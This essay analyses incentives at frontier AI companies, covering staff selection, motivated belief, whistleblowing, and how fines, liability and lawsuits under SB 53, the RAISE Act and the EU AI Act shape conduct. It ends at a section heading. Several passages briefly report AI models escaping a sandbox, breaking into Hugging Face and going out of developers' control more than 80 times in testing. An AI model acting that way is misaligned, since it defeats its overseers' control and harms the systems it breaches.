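Chris Olah, one of the seven founders who control Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican in May when Pope Leo XIV published a letter on AI. He said that every frontier AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He named the need to stay in business, the wish to stay at the frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. However sincere people are, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

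A company can put its interests ahead of safety even when everyone in it is honest. Incentives affect who works there and what they come to believe, and the work may be divided so that nobody is responsible for the whole. Defenders of AI companies sometimes object that explaining conduct by incentives amounts to calling the staff liars, but Olah's account doesn't require anyone to lie. He conceded only that incentives influence conduct, and that admission suits a company known for candour.

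### Who stays and who rises

Suppose half of a company's staff want it to slow down and half don't. If 20 per cent of those who want to slow down leave each year, and 10 per cent of the others, then after five years only 36 per cent of the remaining original staff will want to slow down, even though nobody has changed their mind or been fired. Hiring can have the same effect, because people with strong objections may never apply. It can also change the balance quickly, since in a company that doubles its staff every year, the original staff make up at most an eighth of the total after three years.

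If AI companies promoted only people who weren't worried about safety, senior staff should be less worried than their juniors. But Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks may know the safety teams best, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere in the company, and senior people may be more concerned because they have seen more evidence. Selection could also act on what people conclude from their worry. A manager who thinks AI might kill everyone can rise at a frontier company if they infer that a careful company has to develop advanced AI first, but will probably leave if they infer that the company should stop.

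Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible.

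Selection can also make companies less alike. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a large alignment team there, joined Anthropic in 2024. Moves like these leave OpenAI with fewer cautious people and Anthropic with more.

### Why a convenient belief can be sincere

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is convenient. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people value for reasons besides accuracy. In its model, a person first receives good or bad news, and can accept bad news, play it down or forget it. The person then acts on the resulting belief and feels better or worse because of it. Finally, the truth comes out. An accurate belief leads to better decisions, while an overly optimistic one comforts people, keeps them working and helps them convince others. People distort the news when those benefits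 outweigh the expected harm of being wrong, usually without noticing.

In a simplified form, someone plays down bad news when

*A* > *qL*,

where *A* is what the comfortable belief is worth to them, *L* is what they lose if it is wrong, and *q* is the chance that their own decision makes the difference. Take an engineer who would value avoiding a disaster at $10 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it by objecting. Seeing the danger clearly is then worth only $1,000, which is less than most people would give to feel that their job does good. Someone who cares about strangers has a larger *L*, and so more reason to be accurate. But *A* is larger too, since a person with no conscience has no need to believe that the work is right.

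Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that the temptation towards self-serving reasoning grows with people's stake in a project, if they can't easily sell that stake, as with unvested shares or specialised skills. Intelligence may not protect them from it. In studies they cite, people who scored well on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone to self-serving reasoning on neutral questions, but more prone to it on charged ones such as climate change.

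Denial can also spread when colleagues press on with a dangerous project after bad news. They make the bad outcome worse, which makes the news harder for everyone else to face. If the project were harmless, their optimism would make the news easier to face. Bénabou and Tirole call this spread of denial "Mutually Assured Delusion". It is most likely where people share a common fate and where disasters are rare but severe, and it tends to pass from top managers downwards. Their examples include NASA, where engineers and managers reinterpreted worsening faults in the space shuttle as acceptable.

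### Taking sides in a lawsuit

A personal stake can bias judgement within an hour. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's. Before bargaining, each judged what a neutral outsider would call a fair settlement and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Some learned their side before reading and others only afterwards. Bénabou and Tirole report that the two sides' judgements of fairness and of the award were much further apart when people knew their side first. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people weighing information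 selectively.

In a later experiment, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) had 98 business students bargain in pairs over a lawsuit in which the judge had awarded $30,560. Half of the pairs were asked to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
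| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Babcock and colleagues cite an older study of fairness judgments by Messick and Sentis. Participants learned that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and said what would be fair pay for ten hours. Those who had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those judging another person's ten hours said $30.29. The same hourly rate would give $35.71 and the same total would give $25, so each group could defend its answer on principle.

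Warning people about the bias had no effect in Babcock and Loewenstein's earlier research. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune. Olah's awareness of Anthropic's incentives may therefore protect the company less than one would hope. Writing down the case against a release before deciding on it might help more. However, the research subjects were students playing for small sums or course grades.

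For someone who wants to stay at an AI company, the belief that others will build the technology anyway, and do it worse, is probably more useful than the belief that it is safe. People can work there without believing it is safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), Coxon said there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. The belief that others would do worse may still be true, and its convenience is not evidence against it. But if the staff at each of four companies thought their own company was the most responsible, at least three of the groups would be wrong.

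### Ten reasonable risks

People who see the danger clearly may control too little of the work to act on it, because training a model, testing it, filtering its answers and selling it are separate jobs. Suppose that ten teams each accept a 1 per cent chance that their part will cause a disaster, which each considers small compared with the good the product could do. If the risks are independent, the company has accepted a risk of nearly 10 per cent, although no team decided to accept that much. The teams may also rely on one another's checks. One OpenAI team had an early warning before the Hugging Face breach, but the company did not act on it in time.

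Refusing to take part is hard for a similar reason. An engineer who won't work on a release gives up pay and influence, but delays the release only a little, until someone less suited takes over. If every colleague refused too, the release would stop, but each would have to trust the others to follow through on refusing. OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, when Microsoft's job offer had removed most of the risk.

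Divided responsibility could lead a company to behave worse than the people in it. This explanation applies less well to large decisions, because a chief executive who approves a launch is responsible for all of it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's leaders used their authority to delay their next model. Divided responsibility probably matters more for warnings that never reach a company's leaders.

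### Workers who accept less for a mission

Staff who care about safety also give a company a selfish reason to keep its mission. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses an effort *e*, which is also the chance that a project succeeds, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. Success is worth *π* to the employer, who pays the worker a bonus *b* for it. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth *θ* from success. The worker does best by choosing

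*e* = *b* + *θ*.

The employer keeps *π* − *b* from each success, so its expected profit is (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*). In the simplest case, where the worker gets no fixed wage and has no better offer elsewhere, that profit is highest when

*b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2.

The table sets *π* at 1.

| | Worker shares the mission (*θ* = 0.4) | Worker doesn't (*θ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.30 | 0.50 |
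| Chance of success | 70% | 50% |
| Worker's expected pay | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Employer's expected profit | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The committed worker works harder for less money. If the employer drops the mission, it has to pay a larger bonus for less effort and loses about half of its profit. An employer that cares only about money will therefore keep the mission unless dropping it would raise the value of success from 1 to more than 1.4.

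That protection is weaker than it looks, because *θ* depends on what workers think the mission is. An employer can change course and keep their effort if it persuades them that the change still serves the mission. Committed workers may also put their effort into racing. If Anthropic's staff believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead in AI development, their idealism makes it cheaper for the company to compete.

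### What insiders have given up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest after six, so he lost all of them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which probably made the loss easier to bear. His choice fits Besley and Ghatak's model, since the pay that had been enough while he believed in the work was no longer enough. It isn't evidence that Anthropic had dropped its mission. Coxon told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that racing would force it to. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

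Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a leader of safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 because he could not reconcile the work with his values. Anthropic announced later that month that it was giving up its duty to pause, so his resignation was not a response to that announcement.

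Statements from people who stay are weaker evidence. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, and people often overestimate their own generosity, as the students Epley and Dunning studied did. People who resign also have a reason to hold on to their beliefs, because they would rather not have given up a career for nothing.

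### Why resignations misrepresent the staff

Two companies of 5,000 people could have the same number of public resignations even if ten times as many employees at the first think their company is reckless. If 2,000 people at the first company think so and 1 in 100 of them resigns in public, outsiders see 20 resignations. They also see 20 at the second company if 200 people think so and 1 in 10 of them resigns in public.

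Some alarmed employees stay because they expect to do more good inside. Many of those who shared worries privately for a 2024 report to the US State Department believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, one of the report's authors told TIME (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). After Coxon left, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, helped announce a group for concerned staff and urged those who remained to ask how to use their leverage.

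Others keep quiet to protect their money and reputation. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had withheld a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt risky. When asked why, 42 per cent said they feared an industry blacklist and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares. The survey was not limited to frontier companies, and its question covered doubts about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so it can't show how many frontier staff are hiding fears of catastrophe.

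Resignations can also make employees seem more alarmed than they are. People who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute rarely make the news, and content employees have little reason to post about it. Anonymous interviews have a similar bias. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, a tiny part of the two companies' staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that some of them feared leaders would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and six days later it announced its delay. Staff pressure may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

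Many more people, 1,324 according to Willison (2026), signed the July petition for tools to slow AI development. But Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too, so employees could add their names without defying their managers. The petition also did not ask any company to stop.

A repeated anonymous survey of all staff, including those who later leave, could help separate selection from motivated belief. If the same people became more worried once they could sell their shares, that would suggest motivated belief. If individuals' views stayed the same while the company's average changed, selection would be the better explanation.

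## Does law change conduct by changing incentives?

Employees who think their company is moving too fast can argue, resign or keep quiet. A government can threaten the company with a penalty. The economist Gary Becker worked out how a self-interested actor would respond to such a threat in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Say that breaking a rule would bring a gain of *G*, that the chance of punishment is *p* and that the penalty is *F*. The actor complies when

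*pF* > *G*.

Law can deter an act by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. If a company would gain $1 million from a breach and has a 1 in 10 chance of punishment, the fine has to exceed $10 million. Becker's full version also allows for attitudes to risk. He showed that if offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment, as is commonly believed, then they like risk. If companies respond in the same way, catching more breaches will deter them more than raising the maximum fine.

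A legal penalty adds one term to the formula for keeping promises. A company that bears a cost *C* by complying, would lose *B* in trust and staff by not complying, and gives weight *w* to the harm *D* that others would suffer now complies when

*C* < *pF* + *B* + *wD*.

### Eight minutes of revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report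 an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

Unlike the American laws, which set their maximum fines in dollars, the AI Act ties its maximum to the size of the company. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. It can do so even if the company was only negligent.

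In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. Mowshowitz puts its 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion.

| | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Largest gain it deters if the chance of a fine is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes | $1.5 million |
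| AI Act, fine imposed in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours | $69 million |
| AI Act, fine imposed in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days | About $750 million |

The last row assumes that Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. The European limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's maximum fine will be about eleven times higher in January than in December.

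By Becker's rule, the American fines could be enough to make a purely selfish company write its reports on time, which takes only some staff time, but not to make it hold back a valuable model because its own framework required a delay. SB 53 sets the same $1 million limit for a late document and for breaking the framework, although breaking the framework could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors might find several violations in one episode, but they would need hundreds to outweigh that gain. The European fine is large enough to make most precautions worthwhile, but it would not outweigh the highest estimate of what Anthropic's six-week delay could cost, which is $2.6 billion in one quarter.

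American legislators had considered much larger penalties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits on those fines as 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

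### Costs beyond the fine

A company that breaks these laws may lose more from exposure than from the fine. Customers, recruits and journalists can check published risk assessments, which raises *B*. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Shareholders can also sue a listed company over a false safety report. At Anthropic's value on 30 November, a 5 per cent fall in its share price would cost its owners about $71 billion. Such suits usually settle for a small fraction of the loss, but even 1 per cent of that loss would be $710 million.

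SB 53 raises the chance of detection by protecting whistleblowers. If 20 employees know of a breach and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 64 per cent. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 88 per cent. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and most engineers at a frontier company do other work.

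Losing access to a market would cost more than any of the American fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If a tenth of Anthropic's sales came from the European Union, a three-month ban on all of its models would cost about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. New York forbids large companies to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, and Anthropic earns $1,000 in less than half a second. The ban will therefore matter only if a court will enforce it.

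Disclosure laws can also miss the events that people most want to know about. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive, so KQED goes a little too far in saying the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover similar incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

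### Damage larger than the company

Regulators usually fine a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, while liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In principle, liability corrects the externality, because a company that expects to pay for all the damage has the same reason to prevent it as the people who would suffer.

However, a company cannot pay more than it has. The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 and called it the "judgment proof problem". Once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, greater damage does not increase what it can lose in a lawsuit. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June and the money it raised in November come to about $212 billion, assuming it has spent none of it. The table applies that limit to the earlier example of a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster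 from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

| Damage from the disaster | Expected damage the precaution prevents each year | Expected payments it saves the company each year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $212 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $212 million |

Creditors could also take the business itself, which investors valued at $1.42 trillion at the end of November, but it would be worth far less after causing a trillion-dollar disaster.

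The figures in the last column assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that took proper care owes nothing. In the example, a careless company expects to pay 0.2 per cent of $212 billion, or $424 million a year. If taking the precaution counts as proper care, the company saves the whole $424 million instead of the half it would save under strict liability. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to decide what proper care would have been for a technology that even its makers poorly understand.

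Governments could require AI companies to carry insurance, so that someone can pay for the harm they cause. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers can pay only so much. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. A $10 trillion disaster would cost more than 600 times that amount.

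The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the part of the catastrophic harm that the company could not have paid for. If one such accident in a thousand turns into a $10 trillion disaster, and the company could pay only $212 billion, each small accident should cost the company nearly $10 billion on top of the actual damage. The company would pay while it still existed, and would have a reason to prevent the small accidents as well.

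Weil's proposal for heavy damages after near misses would be hard to apply because no court knows whether the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the Hugging Face breach did $10 million of damage, that ruling would usually limit punitive damages to about $90 million. Weil recognises that existing law would have to change. The proposal also depends on reliable reporting, because heavy damages would give companies a strong reason to hide near misses.

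### The states against OpenAI

In 2026 ten American states sued OpenAI, relying mainly on laws much older than its products. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued first, in June. His ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), and he is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. He also sued Sam Altman personally, which could deter a chief executive in a way that a corporate fine does not, because shareholders bear most of the fine. However, companies often cover their executives' legal costs.

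Eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a similar approach won $942 million from Meta, which is well under 1 per cent of that company's yearly revenue. The states want court orders as well as money. Some want data collected unlawfully from minors to be deleted, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a broader demand, that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would affect OpenAI's competitive position, which none of the American fines could do.

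California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta had also had incidents, but that does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

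Bonta's claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not violations of SB 53, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalty for each defendant is $200,000. But California's courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Becker's rule is difficult to use here because *F* could be either number, and OpenAI can hardly know which to expect.

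California also wants OpenAI to give up any profit it made from the alleged misconduct. In Becker's terms, an offender who is caught then loses *G* as well as paying the fine, so a selfish company complies when

*p*(*G* + *F*) > *G*.

If a breach would gain the company $50 million and the chance of punishment is one half, a fine alone has to exceed $100 million to deter it. If the company also has to give up its gain when punished, a fine of just over $50 million is enough. Showing how much OpenAI gained from one careless test will be hard.

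The nuisance claim resembles Weil's idea because California is asking the court to act on what might have happened. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

### Do penalties deter companies in other industries?

Criminologists have looked for the effect that Becker predicted, with mixed results. Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime in a 2016 review. They defined corporate crime broadly and compared measures including new laws, punishments, inspections and advice from regulators. Crime fell most reliably when agencies used several measures together. Regular inspections with some education or cooperation also looked promising, but the evidence that new laws or punishments work alone was much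 weaker. Few of the studies were experiments, so some may have missed real effects. Regulators also punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment look useless.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided that problem in a 2012 study in *Science*. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no detectable harm to sales, jobs or the companies' chances of survival.

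Because the agency chose which companies to inspect at random, this is strong evidence that inspections can change what companies do. It is weaker evidence for Becker's explanation, because managers may have been responding to a hazard the inspector pointed out rather than to fear of a fine. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, since inspectors have long experience of unguarded machines and accidents at work are common enough to count.

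Of the three AI laws, the European one comes closest to providing for inspections, because the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can fine a company that refuses. Under SB 53, California relies mostly on company reports, whistleblower disclosures and prosecutors' own investigations.

### A fine that made people later

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that a fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. In a study published in 2000, they recorded how often parents were late collecting their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness at those centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

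One explanation is that the fine crowded out parents' guilt about keeping a teacher waiting, because they now felt that they were paying for the time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they kept coming late. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Ten day-care centres are a small sample, and a fine of $270 would surely have produced a different result.

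Both explanations could apply to a frontier company. An engineer who would never knowingly break a safety rule might feel differently about doing so once lawyers have estimated that a breach would cost the company $1 million. If the law sets a maximum fine, managers also know the most that the state will take for one violation. The danger is greatest when the fine is small and the duty depends on the goodwill of staff, as with a thorough search for a model's faults. It is smaller for a duty that nobody felt strongly about, such as filing a form. A public finding that a company broke a safety law would also carry some disgrace, unlike a charge on a day-care bill.

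### Obeying without fear

Many people obey laws that nobody is likely to enforce. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their belief that the authorities were legitimate, and so entitled to obedience, was a better predictor of how well they said they obeyed the law than their estimate of the risk of being caught. Fair treatment by the police and courts strengthened that belief. The study relied on what people said about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, so it is limited evidence about decisions worth billions of dollars.

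Inside a company, the law's legitimacy probably matters most where outsiders can see least. SB 53 requires companies to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. An employee who respects the law may write a candid assessment and object if a manager softens it, while one who thinks the law is for show may write whatever will be accepted. Respect for the law gives less protection against senior leaders deciding to accept a fine, because a few people can make that decision after comparing the fine with the cost of complying.

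In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law can also work without penalties by changing what people expect of one another. Suppose two drivers reach a junction at the same time. Each would rather go first, but both most want to avoid a crash. A sign telling one of them to give way settles who goes first, even with no police nearby, because each driver now expects the other to follow it.

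A law can change conduct by changing what each side expects of the other only if each side prefers holding back to a collision. Frontier companies are in a similar position in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each does better to slow down if it expects the others to. A law with a trivial fine could then stop a race, provided that every company believed its rivals would obey. Published reports would help by letting companies check whether their rivals were obeying. If each company does better to race whatever the others do, expectations make no difference, and the penalty has to outweigh the gain from racing. SB 53 can't do much to coordinate a slowdown, because each company writes its own framework and the law sets no common limit on speed.

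### What has changed since January?

There is little measured change in AI companies' conduct so far. SB 53's most visible product is the published framework, but the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The law requires them to keep doing so and to follow what they write, but it lets them weaken a framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

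*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early test of the duty to follow a framework. In February a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied. Before 2026 a critic could accuse a company only of breaking its word, but the same accusation can now lead to a civil penalty, though only if the attorney general decides to sue.

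Lawsuits and investigations may have had more influence than the new duties. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued. But it also faced dozens of private suits and bad publicity, so the timing doesn't show which of these pressures mattered. The figure of more than 80 losses of control is a clearer result of legal pressure, because OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, which had opened an investigation into the company. The office later widened its inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta complains that the company left detailed questions unanswered. An investigation can evidently bring out facts that SB 53's reporting rule doesn't require companies to disclose, but these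 facts concern what OpenAI had already done and don't show that it now tests its models more safely because of the law.

Researchers will find it hard to isolate the effect of these laws, since the same few companies are subject to all of them and had their worst accidents in the same year. California's first official count of critical safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027. A count of zero would be little evidence of safety, because even the Hugging Face breach did not have to be included.

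## Do AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest?

Some companies bound by these laws have asked for stricter ones. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Dario Amodei called for regulation the same month, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed his proposal. According to The New Indian Express, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

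The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. By this account, AI companies ask for regulation because it profits them. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $10, too little to lobby over, while each company gains $200 million. When an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit, economists call it regulatory capture. Established companies often want barriers against newcomers. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline.

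In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added that selfish supporters of a rule often have sincere allies. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers wanted them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

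Race models offer another explanation. A company that slows down alone loses ground and removes little of the danger, so it may want a law that slows everyone. On either account, the company backs a rule when

*R* > *C*,

where *C* is what the rule costs it and *R* is what it gains because its rivals must obey too. For Stigler, *R* is business taken from companies that can't afford to comply. In a race, *R* is the danger that disappears when everyone slows down. A call for regulation shows only that the company expects *R* to be larger than *C*, or wants people to think so. Both reasons may also apply to the same company. The New Indian Express points out that if models needed a certificate at each new level of capability, the companies' ranking would freeze on the day the rule took effect.

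### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. He wrote that pacing together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In November he outlined a law with five parts. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, lists them. The last column below is a rough judgement.

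| Part of the law | What a frontier company would have to do | Cost to Anthropic compared with its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers before training a new model or using it internally | Lower, since it has already begun |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed bodies, and accept a ban if the risk is too great | Similar |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Lower, since it already works with some |
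| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve later ones | Higher, if its models speed up research the most |
| Pacing | Stop training or using a model that is too capable for its safeguards | Higher if it reaches the limit first, lower if its safeguards are better |

The speed limit is hard to explain as an attack on weaker rivals. If a new model would make Anthropic's research 10 per cent faster, Anthropic loses seven and a half days of progress in a 75-day wait, while a rival whose new model would add only 5 per cent loses less than four. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that the 14-day wait Anthropic has set itself is much shorter. A company in a race would behave this way, because it can accept a longer wait if its rivals wait too, but so would a company that asked for strict rules because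 it didn't expect Congress to pass them.

Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so small developers would be exempt. Companies would bear the cost of the delays. Under Amodei's November outline, the embedded evaluators could come from private organisations licensed by the government or from the government itself, in which case taxpayers might pay them.

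OpenAI's November proposals are less specific. On November 4, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (2026). Jolyen mentions no exemptions and doesn't say how the assessors would be paid. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would bind the leading companies first, but the cost to those companies depends on where lawmakers set them.

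### The cartel charge

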